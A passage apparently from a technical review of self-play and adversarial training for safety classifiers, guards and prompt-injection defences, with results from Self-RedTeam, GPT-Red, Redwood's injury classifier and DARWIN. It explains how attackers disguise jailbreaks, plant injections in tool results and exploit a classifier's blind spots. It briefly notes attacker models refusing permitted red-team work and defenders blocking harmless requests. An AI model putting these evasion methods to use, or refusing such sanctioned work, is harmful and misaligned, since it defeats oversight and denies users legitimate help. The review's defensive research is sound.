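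The five tactics in the table account for 99.2% of the self-play attacks, leaving less than 1% for the other thirty on the list. So Self-RedTeam's attacker has a wider range than one that has settled on a single trick, but it rarely uses most of the tactics people already know about. WildJailbreak's attacks come from the same project as the list of tactics, and a breakdown of the defender's failures on them by tactic would show whether it fails mostly on those its attacker had dropped.

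Liu and colleagues offer perplexity, which is high when a model gives a text a low probability, as further evidence of novelty. The self-play attacks have a perplexity of 24.7 under the untrained model, compared with 8.6 for another set. That other set came from the attacker trained against a fixed defender, according to the main text, but from the untrained attacker, according to an appendix. Clumsy or garbled text also has high perplexity, so the figure doesn't show that the attacks are good.

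### Varied wording and coverage of real inputs

Self-BLEU and the SBERT measure compare attacks only with each other. A thousand varied English prompts about weapons could score as well as a thousand varied French prompts about fraud, though a classifier trained on the first set might do badly on the second. The scores also depend on the seeds, so an attacker that returned every seed unchanged would get the same diversity score as the seed collection.

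Measuring coverage would require a sample of real inputs and the distance from each one to the nearest training prompt. Even a short distance might not mean the input is covered, because two prompts can be close in general meaning while only one is harmful.

Results from Self-RedTeam also suggest that the diversity score is a weak guide to how well the defender will do. Liu and colleagues found that attacks were least diverse when neither player reasoned privately before writing. Yet on Qwen2.5 3B, without the extra training on ordinary instructions, WildJailbreak's attacks succeeded against this version's defender 31.6% of the time, compared with 51.0% when the players could reason. Some of that advantage came from caution, since the defender also answered fewer harmless prompts (89.2% compared with 94.8%). On the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, the version with reasoning resisted more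 attacks, by 5.5 and 3.6 percentage points. These comparisons don't show that a more diverse attacker reliably produces a safer model, though they can't isolate the effect of diversity because removing the reasoning changes the defender as well as the attacker.

### When one model plays both roles

Another possible cause of narrowing is the standstill that, according to La Malfa and colleagues, Self-RedTeam's shared weights can produce. They write the combined training update, for a prompt x, an answer y and the defender's reward r, as the average of

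r(x, y) · [∇ log π(y | x) − ∇ log π(x)]

Here π is the model, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in its weights that most increases the probability of the answer. The second term is the corresponding change for the attack, with a minus sign, so each update pushes the probabilities of the answer and the attack in opposite directions.

How much one role's training disturbs the other depends on the angle between their gradients, the directions in which each role's training pushes the weights. If the defender takes a small step of size η, the attacker's expected reward changes by about

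η · ⟨attacker's gradient, defender's gradient⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product of the two gradients. If it is positive, the gradients point in similar directions, and improving the defence also improves the attacks. Opposite directions make it negative, and a better defence then weakens the attacks. If it is zero, the roles don't interfere, to a first approximation.

The formula shows that interference is possible but not how strong it is. La Malfa and colleagues omit the roles' instructions from their equations for simplicity. In practice the model receives a different instruction in each role, and it might follow them using largely separate parts of its network.

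Llama models sometimes refuse to write attacks when trained as the attacker. Liu and colleagues think this happens because the base model's safety training carries over into the attacking role. They sampled thousands of attacks from the second half of training and counted the refusals. Llama 3.1 8B refused 25.3% of the time, and a version with its refusal behaviour removed beforehand still refused 7.2% of the time. None of the three Qwen models refused more than about 0.1% of the time. One Llama attacker even declined to rewrite a harmless question about the rise of the Khmer Rouge. Each refusal leaves the defender with one fewer attack to learn from.

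They keep a single model anyway because a second one would double the memory needed, and because a model that attacks itself may find its own blind spots, whereas a separate attacker might train the defender to resist only that attacker's usual methods. Llama's defender still became much safer despite the refusals.

### Separate adapters on a frozen base

In Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), La Malfa and colleagues freeze the base model and give the attacker and defender separate small sets of added weights, called adapters. For Qwen2.5 7B, the smaller of their two adapter sizes has about 80 million weights, or 1.1% of the model. Training the defender's adapter doesn't change the attacker's, so the players influence each other only through the prompts and answers they exchange.

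They tested the attackers on 100 harmful requests, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each answer gave substantial harmful help. The first two rows below show attacks on the original Qwen model. The last two show cross-play, in which each method's attacker is tested against the other method's defender.

| Attacker | Defender | Success, 3B | Success, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | original Qwen2.5 | 18% | 9% |
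| ABS | original Qwen2.5 | 35% | 24% |
| Self-RedTeam | ABS | 6% | 6% |
| ABS | Self-RedTeam | 17% | 18% |

The rows with a common target are better evidence about the attackers because only the attacker differs. In cross-play both players differ, so the gap between 6% and 17% could come from stronger attacks, a stronger defender or both. The cross-play attacks come from outside each defender's training, though they start from the same kind of seed. With 100 requests per cell, each percentage is uncertain by several points.

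The ABS attacks were more effective, but they probably did not cover a wider range. They were much longer, averaging 251 tokens compared with 90 for the 7-billion-parameter model, and their wording was somewhat more varied at all three model sizes. Their meanings were more varied at 7B, slightly less varied at 3B, and about as varied at 14B. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the two methods' attacks cover similar meanings and attribute the ABS attacks' greater success to their length and wording.

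Stronger attackers didn't consistently produce stronger defenders. With the smallest model, ABS did far better than Self-RedTeam on published attack collections, which neither attacker wrote. On WildGuardTest, 12.2% of attacks succeeded against ABS, compared with 23.4% against Self-RedTeam. On HarmBench, the rates were 8.8% and 15.6%. With the 14-billion-parameter model, ABS did worse on three of the four collections, including HarmBench, where 9.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with 5.6% for Self-RedTeam.

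Self-RedTeam trains every weight in the model, while ABS trains a few percent at most. At 14B, the disadvantage of training so few weights may outweigh the benefit of separating the roles. Training one adapter for both roles would help tell these effects apart. Some adapter training runs also collapsed, and the model then wrote nonsense such as long rows of exclamation marks.

### An archive of tested strategies

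Another way to stop an attacker from dropping tactics is to store the tactics outside its weights. DARWIN keeps a pool of strategies, and *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) relies entirely on such a store because its attacker's weights never change. Its defender is a guard that reads a written policy, such as a limit on bank transfers, and decides whether an AI agent's proposed action may go ahead. The guard is similar to a safety classifier, but it judges actions against a policy instead of judging text for harm.

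The attacker is a Claude model from Anthropic that looks up strategies in the archive. Each of the ten rounds works as follows:

1. The attacker uses strategies from the archive to turn 100 seeds for policy violations into requests, in four versions each. Another 100 seeds supply harmless requests.
2. An agent that hasn't seen the policy proposes actions in response, and the guard judges them.
3. The actions run in a sandbox, whether or not the guard would have blocked them, and a program checks the results against the policy.
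4. The guard trains on equal numbers of violations and permitted actions. These include some of its own errors and examples saved from earlier rounds.
5. The attacker proposes new strategies based on what worked and what failed. The ones that pass a test join the archive.

To enter the archive, a strategy normally has to get at least one violation past the guard that the old archive couldn't, and gain more such cases than it loses. A strategy can also enter as "exploration" if it gets at least one violation through without lowering the total. The archive grew from 18 strategies to 25. Four of the additions met the stricter standard, with six new successes between them, and the other three entered as exploration.

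The control run used the same procedure, but its archive stayed at the original 18 strategies. The guard can respond to an action at several levels, including asking for verification, but only the highest level blocks it. Shang and colleagues scored the guards under this normal rule and again as if every flagged action had been blocked:

| Guard | Attacks missed, normal rule | Harmless tasks blocked, normal rule | Attacks missed, every flag blocks | Harmless tasks blocked, every flag blocks |
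|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 14.6% |
| Fixed archive | 10.8% | 6.7% | 2.8% | 12.5% |
| Growing archive | 8.2% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 12.5% |

Most of the improvement under the normal rule comes from training with the fixed archive, which lowers the rate of missed attacks by 8.8 percentage points. The growing archive lowers it by another 2.6 points. But under the stricter rule, the guard trained with the growing archive misses one more attack than the guard trained with the fixed archive. In 13 of the 15 attacks that only the growing-archive guard stopped, the fixed-archive guard had flagged the violation but hadn't blocked the action. The new strategies therefore mostly made the guard more likely to block violations it could already recognise, much as a lower threshold would.

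The test attacks came from scenarios the guard hadn't trained on, but the same procedure built them from the same policy templates. On a second test, with scenario groups that were absent from training, missed attacks fell from 9.2% to 7.9%, and the confidence interval for the difference reached zero. On VIOLA, a benchmark that another group built, Shang and colleagues found that the fixed-archive guard missed 23 of 96 violating runs and the growing-archive guard missed 18. Each wrongly blocked something in 12 of the 18 harmless runs. They had used VIOLA's test set to adapt its format for the guard, so this test wasn't entirely independent either. Each version of the guard comes from a single training run, and another run might close the small gap between them.

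### Replay of past failures

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Safety Self-Play, which keeps individual cases that either player handled badly rather than an archive of the attacker's strategies. The same language model plays both attacker and defender, with the defender learning to refuse. A judge scores each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request). The defender's reward is (5 − score)/4 and the attacker's is (score − 1)/4, so the two always add up to 1.

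If the defender's reward falls below a threshold, the attack prompt goes into a pool. If the attacker's reward falls below its own threshold, the original harmful request goes into a second pool. The second pool should help widen the attacker's range, because the attacker has to return to requests it has no working trick for yet.

To choose what to replay, the system gives every stored item a priority:

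(1 − r) + c · √(ln N / (n + 1))

Here r is the item's latest reward, n is the number of times the system has replayed it, N is the size of the pool, and c sets how much weight rarely replayed items get. In a pool of 1,000 items with c = 0.2, an attack with a reward of 0.2 and nine replays has a priority of 0.97. An attack with a reward of 0.4 and no replays has a priority of 1.13, so the system replays it first, even though the model currently handles it better.

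The system deletes an item from the pool once its reward reaches the threshold. This keeps training focused on unsolved cases, but it weakens the protection against forgetting. If the model later loses its resistance to a deleted attack, the system will detect this only if the attacker happens to write something similar again.

Wang and colleagues tested the defender with six published attack methods from outside the training loop. On Qwen2.5 7B, Safety Self-Play reduced attack success rates from between 38.6% and 94.5% to between 1.3% and 3.0%. With ACE-Safety, the strongest rival overall, the rates were between 2.5% and 5.2%. On Vicuna 7B the two defenses had closer results, and Safety Self-Play did slightly worse against three of the six attacks.

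These figures compare whole systems, so they can't isolate the replay's contribution. Attack success rates also don't measure whether the defender refuses too much. That is a concern here because all 5,000 training requests were harmful and a refusal earns the full reward, so a model that refused everything would do perfectly in training.

### Attacks from which the defender can learn

An attack that always succeeds can also teach the defender too little. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a system for agents that use tools, has the defender attempt each task several times and gives each attempt a reward between −2 and 2 for safety and usefulness. The defender learns by comparing its attempts at the same task. If all of them get −2, the attacker gets the highest possible reward, but the defender has no better attempt to learn from. If half get 2 and half get −2, the attacker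 gets a lower reward and the defender learns more.

Wang and colleagues therefore give each task a weight according to how much the defender's reward varies:

weight = 1 + λ · (σ − σ̄) / (largest distance of any task's σ from σ̄)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the defender's rewards on the task, σ̄ is the average σ over all tasks from the same seed, and λ sets the strength of the effect. If λ is 0.5 and the two tasks just described are the only ones, the hopeless task gets a weight of 0.5 and the instructive one gets 1.5.

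However, the weight changes the size of an update but not its direction. The attacker compares its tasks with each other, so in this example the hopeless task counts as a success (+1) and the instructive one as a failure (−1). After weighting, the values are +0.5 and −1.5, so the attacker still learns to write more tasks like the hopeless one and moves away from the instructive one faster than before. The weighting helps more when several tasks are about equally hard and only some give varied results.

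AgentSafeEvo also widens the attacker's range more directly. Its attacker composes a whole task, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the results the tools return, rather than only rewriting a prompt. The attacker's initial training covers 50 scenarios, about 7,000 tools and six categories of attack. In the control condition, the attacker stays fixed after this training and only the defender keeps learning. The safety tests are published benchmarks from outside the training loop, and Wang and colleagues report that the defender became more robust to attacks without losing general ability.

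TriPlay-RL, a 2026 system by Tan and colleagues, adds a third trained role to the attacker and defender, which La Malfa and colleagues describe as an evaluator meant to stabilise training. A fixed evaluator may misjudge new kinds of attack, and the attacker's reward then depends on those mistakes. An evaluator trained alongside the attacker and defender could adapt to new attacks, but it could also learn errors that benefit them. Testing such a system properly would require attacks and an evaluator from outside its training.

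### Populations of attackers and defenders

The remedy with the most direct evidence for classifiers is to train several attackers and defenders at once. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue that a single attacker-defender pair settles on one strategy, after which neither side learns much. This isn't inevitable, since Self-RedTeam's attacker kept five tactics in regular use. *Peer Pressure* mainly applies its algorithm to code review, where attackers hide security flaws in changes to a program and defenders look for them. It also uses the algorithm to train a guard against jailbreaks, with attackers that rewrite harmful prompts.

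Each side has four players, all of them adapters on one frozen base model. Two players from the same side face the same task and the same opponents, and each earns credit only for doing better than the other:

credit = own reward − average reward of the peers on the same task

Suppose two attackers earn 0.7 and 0.5 on an easy task, and the average over all tasks is 0.3. Both scores are above that average, so using it as the baseline would reinforce both attacks. Comparing each attacker with the other instead gives credits of +0.2 and −0.2, so training reinforces only the better attack.

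Every 50 rounds, a tournament removes the lowest-ranked player and replaces it with a slightly altered copy of a surviving player or a blend of two. The ranking combines a player's record against its opponents with how much its strategy differs from that of its most similar peer, so an attacker with an unusual method can survive a mediocre record. After training, Pahwa and colleagues keep only the best defender, so running it takes no more compute than running one trained in a single attacker-defender pair.

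They tested the guards in front of a Qwen3.5 model, using the prompts in WildGuardTest. Two judges scored the answers, and neither had taken part in training. The last column shows how many of XSTest's 250 safe prompts the system refused:

| Guard | Attacks that succeed, first judge | Attacks that succeed, second judge | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 37.1% | 2.1% |
| WildGuard, as released | 8.9% | 9.6% | 4.2% |
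| Trained on fixed data | 9.2% | 9.9% | 3.5% |
| Single attacker and defender | 8.2% | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| Population, general average | 5.9% | 6.5% | 3.9% |
| Population, peers on the same task | 4.6% | 5.3% | 3.8% |

All three versions with a learning attacker had the same training budget. Attack success is one point lower with a single pair than with fixed data. Using a population lowers it by another 2.3 points, and adding the comparison with peers lowers it by 1.3 more. Refusals of safe prompts hardly change, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from blocking more of everything. However, this was measured on 250 prompts written to test exaggerated caution, which are weak evidence about ordinary traffic.

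The attacks in this test came from outside the training loop, but they weren't entirely unfamiliar, because the guard was trained on the same corpus as WildGuard, and WildGuardTest belongs to the same project. Pahwa and colleagues also tested the guard on prompts from one of their own attackers. That attacker's success rate against WildGuard had risen from 12.4% to 27.8% during training, while the same prompts succeeded 9.3% of the time against their own guard.

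The code-review experiments show the effect of diversity more clearly. Pahwa and colleagues score each defender by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed changes it catches and the share of clean changes it passes, so guessing scores 50%. On four applications the defenders had never seen, the full population scored 64.8% and a single pair 61.4%. Against an attacker that didn't learn, the score was 60.8%. On new examples from the training application, the population beat the single pair by more, 87.0% to 81.0%.

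Without the tournament's removals and the bonus for being different, the attackers' strategies covered 3.2 of six dimensions of concealment instead of 5.4, but the defender's balanced accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

All of these attackers still worked from a fixed list of flaws. As Pahwa and colleagues acknowledge, training changes how an attacker hides a known type of flaw but never which types it can use, and the jailbreak version inherits the blind spots of the classifier that judged its training. Four attackers that rewrite the same seed requests may find more ways to disguise them, but they won't add requests on subjects the seeds leave out.

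## Why harmful inputs from outside training get through

A classifier can often do well in training just by recognising its attacker's habits. If the attacker writes only a narrow range of requests, the classifier may then miss harmful requests outside that range. The narrow range would matter little if the classifier went by what a request asks for, because it would then block a request for forged prescriptions even if its attacker had never written one.

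### Learning the attacker's marks

A mark is a feature that is more common in harmful training prompts than in harmless ones but doesn't make a prompt harmful. It can be a turn of phrase, a typical length or a common disguise. In the earlier example with four kinds of input, disguise and harm always occurred together in training. But a weaker correlation is enough to cause misses, even in a classifier that also considers the request itself.

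Suppose that 90% of the harmful training prompts have an elaborate back story and only 10% of the harmless ones do. A back story then multiplies the odds of harm by 9, and the lack of one divides them by 9. Suppose also that questions about poisons are four times as common among the harmful prompts, so that such a question multiplies the odds by 4. If the two clues are independent and half of the training prompts are harmful, the best possible scores are:

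- poison question with a back story: odds of 4 × 9 = 36 to 1, or 97%
- poison question without a back story: odds of 4 ÷ 9 = 0.44 to 1, or 31%

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier passes the plain question. Its score is correct for the training data, where most prompts without a back story were harmless. Outside training, many harmful requests have no back story, so the lack of one is weak evidence that a request is harmless.

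Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much classifiers depend on such marks. The classifiers are linear probes, which score a prompt using a language model's internal activations as it reads the prompt. Fomin trained them on fixed collections of prompts, without self-play. Of the 17 collections in the main test, six contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a feature that identifies one of these collections also reveals the label.

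Fomin tested the probes on new prompts from familiar collections and on collections they had not trained on. For probes on Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC (the probability that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one) fell from 0.996 on familiar collections to 0.912 on unfamiliar ones. A probe that had not trained on HarmBench classified only 43% of HarmBench prompts correctly, though reading the activations at a different position raised this to 65%.

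To find the marks, Fomin split the activations into features that are easier to interpret, and compared each feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight when one collection was missing. If a weight of 2 drops to 0.2 without a certain collection, the feature was mostly useful for recognising that collection. In each model, 28% to 44% of the most important features depended on particular collections. Reweighting the examples and balancing the classes didn't close the gap.

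*False Sense of Security* (2025), another paper on probes, reports that these classifiers mainly learn how malicious instructions are phrased and which words tend to appear in them. A harmful request without that phrasing or those words could get through.

A self-play attacker's inputs have their own style, like those in any other collection. DuoGuard's classifier can't simply treat that style as a sign of harm, because the generator rewrites harmless seeds too. But the harmful and harmless rewrites follow separate instructions, so they may still differ in ways unrelated to harm.

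### Three kinds of missed input

New types of attack hide a request in a way that training didn't cover. The classifier can miss such a request even when its training covered the subject and the language. For example, if all the harmful requests in its training were inside stories, it may miss the same request when it appears as data to be sorted. A more varied attacker might have produced this disguise during training.

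Languages and formats absent from training are a harder problem because the attacker often can't produce them. A text generator can't produce a picture of a written instruction, for example. The classifier may not be able to read such inputs either. Fomin notes that the guardrails PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard accept only text, so they can't receive the tool descriptions that some attacks on AI agents involve.

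A classifier can miss undisguised harmful requests, even in ordinary English, because it has learned to rely on disguise as a sign of harm, as in the poison example, or because training on disguised prompts has made it worse at plain ones. DARWIN also trains on undisguised originals for this reason. These misses are the easiest to find, since a tester needs only a list of direct questions.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

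Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran an early test of adversarial training on a text classifier and later published an account of its weaknesses. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to build a filter that would almost never miss.

The task in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* was deliberately simple. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, and the classifier had to reject the fourth if anyone was injured in it. An appendix defines an injury as something at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, to a living person or animal. Illness and death also count, as does news that an earlier injury is worse than it seemed. The classifier had 304 million parameters, somewhat fewer than DuoGuard's. People labelled all the examples, and the team treated "unsure" labels as injurious in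 training.

Ziegler and colleagues started with 166,210 labelled snippets, a tenth of them injurious. They then attacked the classifier in three rounds and trained a new version after each:

1. Contractors tried to write injurious snippets that the classifier scored below 5%. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, paraphrased those snippets, and the team kept 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier had passed. When people labelled them, only 21% turned out to be injurious.
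3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. This gave 4,904 examples.

For every example they added, the team removed one of the original snippets, so all versions trained on the same amount of data. Partway through the first and third rounds, they switched the contractors to a retrained classifier to get more varied attacks.

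Afterwards, contractors needed about twice as long to find a snippet that fooled the classifier. These are the average times in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Method of attack | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the rewriting tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |

The new attacks were new snippets, but contractors wrote them by hand or with the same kind of tool as in training. There was also some transfer between methods of attack, since the versions trained only on handwritten snippets and paraphrases already took longer to break with the tool than the original did. Rewrites that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so most of its remaining weaknesses seem to have been there from the start.

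The miss rate on ordinary snippets did not measurably change. The team collected 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 were injurious, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of those. The test could not have detected a moderate change, because two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%.

The low threshold also contributed a lot to the low miss rate. The classifiers rejected anything with a score above roughly 0.2%, including about a quarter of harmless completions. That was acceptable here because the language model could write another sentence, but a chatbot's users can't be expected to retry a quarter of their harmless requests.

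Doubling the time needed to find a failure fell far short of the team's aim. The contractors' successful snippets were often borderline cases, such as a remark that only implied an earlier death. Team members used other tricks with the same tool and found more blatant failures. After the paper came out, one of them spent about 40 minutes on a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, followed by incoherent dialogue. The classifier assigned it a 0.10% probability of injury and let it through.

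The team later said it suspected that much of the measured gain came from telltale signs of its own attacks. On this view, the classifier had learned to treat text that looked like a contractor's rewrite as suspect, without getting much better at detecting injuries elsewhere. The training data encouraged this shortcut. People had labelled 10% of the original snippets injurious, but 62% of the tool-assisted rewrites, so the odds of injury were about fifteen times higher for a rewrite.

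In the follow-up, the classifier still passed more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in a validation set at an ordinary threshold of 0.5, although people had labelled most of them injurious. Its gains therefore came from small increases in very low scores. Such increases would occur if the classifier gave slightly higher scores to anything that looked rewritten, or if it had a slight ability to recognise indirect injuries. The harmless rewrites could help distinguish these explanations, because a classifier that relied on signs of rewriting would block unusually many of them.

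The team argued that more rounds would have removed the telltale signs. If they had retrained the classifier after every small batch, recognisable rewrites would soon have stopped fooling it. The contractors would then have had to write attacks that looked like ordinary stories, which the classifier could have caught only by detecting the injury. This is plausible, but the team didn't test it. It also depends on attackers who can write such snippets and a classifier that can learn from them, and this small classifier had barely learned from the snippets it was given.

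Redwood's adversaries were people, a paraphrasing model and a tool. Ziegler and colleagues report that they tried and failed to train a language model as an attacker. The project is therefore evidence about what classifiers learn from a few rounds of attacks, but only indirect evidence about self-play, where the attacker can adapt thousands of times.

### GPT-Red and prompt injection

The Redwood team also saw a theoretical reason to expect little from a trained attacker. If the attacker and classifier start from the same model, they have roughly the same knowledge, so the classifier should detect any harmful text the attacker can reliably generate. But a system OpenAI described in July 2026 suggests that shared knowledge isn't enough for a good defence. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) started their attacker from the weights of GPT-5.5, and it learned to break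 GPT-5.5 and nearly every other model it faced.

GPT-Red mainly writes prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The defender is a language model, not a classifier, and it succeeds if it ignores the planted instruction and finishes the user's task.

In each round, GPT-Red receives a scenario and a goal, such as getting the defending agent to leak simulated private data. It can change one tool result or a few unprotected files. It tests drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. Programs and other models check that the attack follows the rules, and an attack that breaks them earns no reward. Both sides then learn from the outcome. GPT-Red plays against many defenders, which Wallace and colleagues found keeps it from relying on one kind of attack.

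OpenAI trained GPT-5.6, the model it wanted to protect, on injections generated by the finished GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 therefore benefited from self-play, although it was not one of the models GPT-Red had trained against.

In a smaller but more direct comparison, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could test its drafts, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The defenders that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out direct injections, where the attack is in a message to the model. But OpenAI's own attackers wrote most of the attacks in its benchmarks for direct injection, which may favour a defender that trained against a similar opponent.

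For indirect injections, where the attack is in material from a third party, Wallace and colleagues held out attacks in several different ways:

| Held-out material | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The more successful half of GPT-Red's attacks | Stronger attacks from the same source | Resisted more than 50% and up to 89%, across this row and the next two |
| One dataset from each domain, such as web search | Tasks and scenarios | See above |
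| All tasks for coding agents | The whole domain | See above |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in scenarios from a 2025 contest | Scenarios, with a familiar attacker | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Attacks that people wrote for that contest | The attackers | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error |

GPT-5.6 fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections but on almost half of the hardest held-out indirect attacks, according to *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the system. The difference between these rates doesn't cleanly measure the gap between training and use, because they concern different kinds of injection and the team selected some of the held-out attacks for their strength. Wallace and colleagues also note that errors in labels and scoring make a perfect result impossible on some tests.

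The perfect result against human attacks is limited evidence that GPT-5.6 can withstand human attackers, because people wrote those attacks before the model existed and couldn't adjust them to it. The attacks also weren't very strong. In the contest's scenarios, people found a working attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 13% of cases, compared with 84% for GPT-Red. The test shows that old attacks from a new source no longer work, but people who could experiment on GPT-5.6 might still find others.

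Even a low failure rate lets some harmful inputs through when attackers can try many times. The Decoder's news report *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* puts the success rate of the stronger injections at about 3.8% and notes that a sizeable number would get through in hundreds or thousands of attempts. If every attempt had an independent 3.8% chance, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after 18 attempts and 98% after 100. In practice, some scenarios are probably much easier to attack than others, so repeated attempts on a hard one would be less likely to succeed.

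Training against injections can miss a type of attack, and the gap can later be repaired. An early version of GPT-Red discovered an attack that plants text imitating the defender's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 had had substantial training against injections, but not from strong automated attackers, and it resisted only 5.2% of these attacks. GPT-5.6 resists 95.9%. GPT-Red may not account for all of the improvement, because the two models differ in many other ways. This type of attack was also no longer new by the time of GPT-5.6.

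Robustness to prompt injection may also transfer more easily than the ability to recognise harm. An agent can learn never to obey instructions in a tool result, and this rule works whatever their content and however well they are disguised. A safety classifier has no such rule, because whether a request is harmful depends on its meaning. Programs could also check many of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which made wrong labels, a problem in DuoGuard's training, less likely.

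GPT-Red was trained less on images, multi-turn conversations and requests for forbidden content. Unfamiliar formats are most likely to cause problems in these areas, and Wallace and colleagues plan to expand its training there.

### Classifiers that check reasoning

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) gives an example closer to DuoGuard, because the defender is a classifier that trains alongside its attacker. The defender is a process reward model, which judges whether each step in a mathematical solution is correct. The attacker is a generator that changes a correct step into a wrong one. Both are Llama models with eight billion parameters.

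The classifier earns 1 for a correct judgement and loses 1 for an incorrect one. The generator has its own rewards:

- 1 if the changed step is wrong and the classifier accepts it
- 0 if the step is wrong and the classifier catches it
- −1 if the step is still correct

A program checks whether the step is still correct by comparing it with a reference solution, including the numbers and the order of operations. The generator and classifier take turns training, with five updates per turn. Half of the classifier's training examples are correct steps from the reference solutions, and half are wrong steps from current and past versions of the generator.

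In this arrangement, every correct step comes from the reference solutions and every wrong one from the generator, so the classifier could score well by recognising the generator's style. That skill would be useless in the tests, where a different model solves the problems and the classifier helps it choose among up to five candidates for each step. All the candidates come from the same solver, so the classifier can only help by telling good steps from bad ones.

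The training problems came from a dataset called MATH. "Held out" here means other sets of problems, and errors that a solver made naturally instead of deliberate attacks. The table shows the solver's accuracy in percent, averaged over four solvers, with this classifier and with ReST-MCTS, a method that trains a classifier on examples from a search through possible solutions:

| Test | ReST-MCTS | Adversarial training |
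|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (same source as training) | 89.3 | 88.5 |
| JEEBench | 64.6 | 67.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4 | 78.6 |
| AIME25 | 83.9 | 86.4 |
| AMC | 53.7 | 55.3 |

Adversarial training helped on all four unfamiliar sets but not on the familiar one. Juneja and colleagues report a gain of 5.3 points on JEEBench, but the gains in their detailed results average 3.1. On SciBench, which covers physics and chemistry as well as mathematics, the gain over ReST-MCTS was 1.2 to 1.7 points. With the smallest solver, however, a prompting-only method beat both classifiers on SciBench. Accuracy is also an indirect measure, since it doesn't separate wrong steps the classifier accepted from correct steps it rejected.

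The classifier still repeatedly accepted steps that applied a theorem where its conditions didn't hold, such as a test for alternating series applied to a series that doesn't alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator rarely produced such errors. If they are right, this is a small-scale example of a new type of attack getting through, because the classifier learned to catch the errors its generator produced, and several related ones, but not a type the generator rarely produced.

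### When robustness transfers

The reasoning classifier had a worse problem than Redwood's with marks left by its opponent, yet it improved on problems from outside its training. This is probably because its opponent could adapt: whenever the classifier caught wrong steps by their style, the generator earned more reward by writing steps that looked like the reference solutions. Redwood's team expected more rounds to work this way. Juneja and colleagues didn't vary how often the players took turns, so this explanation remains a conjecture. If it is right, robustness may transfer better when the attacker can keep removing its own marks.

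The attacker must also be able to write something close to the new input. When Juneja and colleagues repeated their experiment with larger models, enlarging the generator improved results more than enlarging the classifier. They think this is because a larger generator produces a broader range of errors. Similarly, GPT-5.6 almost always resists GPT-Red, a familiar attacker, in unfamiliar scenarios, but more attacks succeed in some of the tests that use stronger attacks or whole datasets held out from training.

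None of this helps if the classifier can't learn what the attacks have in common. Redwood's classifier was shown thousands of rewrites and still scored nearly all of them low. The team thought a larger model would have done much better.

DuoGuard's training only partly meets these conditions. Its generator is far larger than its classifier, but two rounds of training give the generator little chance to remove the telltale patterns from its output, and the classifier may be too small to learn the subtler distinctions. The classifier is therefore more likely to catch a familiar trick in new wording than a new trick or a familiar one in a language it has never seen.

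## Why harmless requests from ordinary users get blocked

A classifier that treats a back story as a sign of harm also blocks innocent requests that have one. In the earlier example about poisons, half of the training prompts were harmful and a back story multiplied the odds of harm by 9. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot that uses this classifier for a bedtime story, and explains at length who the dragon is and why it can't sleep. The request has nothing to do with poison, so the score depends almost entirely on the back story. The odds of harm come out at about 9 to 1, which is a score of about 0.9, so the classifier blocks the request at a threshold of 0.5.

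The classifier's score fits the training data, but nearly everyone who sends a request like this is harmless. Several features of the training can cause such errors, and most have little to do with how clever the attacker is.

### Few or unnatural harmless examples

Self-play systems are designed to produce attacks, so harmless prompts are easy to neglect. In DARWIN, Qi and colleagues show the effect of leaving these prompts out by training versions of their classifier without some or all of them.

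DARWIN's attacker is a Mistral model with seven billion parameters whose weights never change. It improves because its collection of disguises grows from 50 to 200. New disguises come from public sources or from combining and altering old ones, and each must get harmful requests past a small test model about 80% of the time before it joins. In training, the attacker disguises harmful prompts so that the classifier passes them and harmless prompts so that the classifier blocks them. It gets up to 20 attempts at each. The classifier trains for 20 rounds, with 500 examples per round:

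| | Disguised | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 25 | 25 |
| Harmless | 225 | 225 |

These are the four kinds of input from the earlier example, and nine out of ten prompts are harmless. Qi and colleagues then removed the disguised harmless prompts, and in another version all the harmless prompts. They measured how many harmless test prompts each version blocked. PIQA consists of questions about everyday physical tasks, and JBB-Benign of harmless requests on sensitive themes:

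| Training data | PIQA blocked | JBB-Benign blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Full mix | 1.2% | 20.0% |
| No disguised harmless prompts | 18.5% | 41.0% |
| No harmless prompts | 41.8% | 75.0% |

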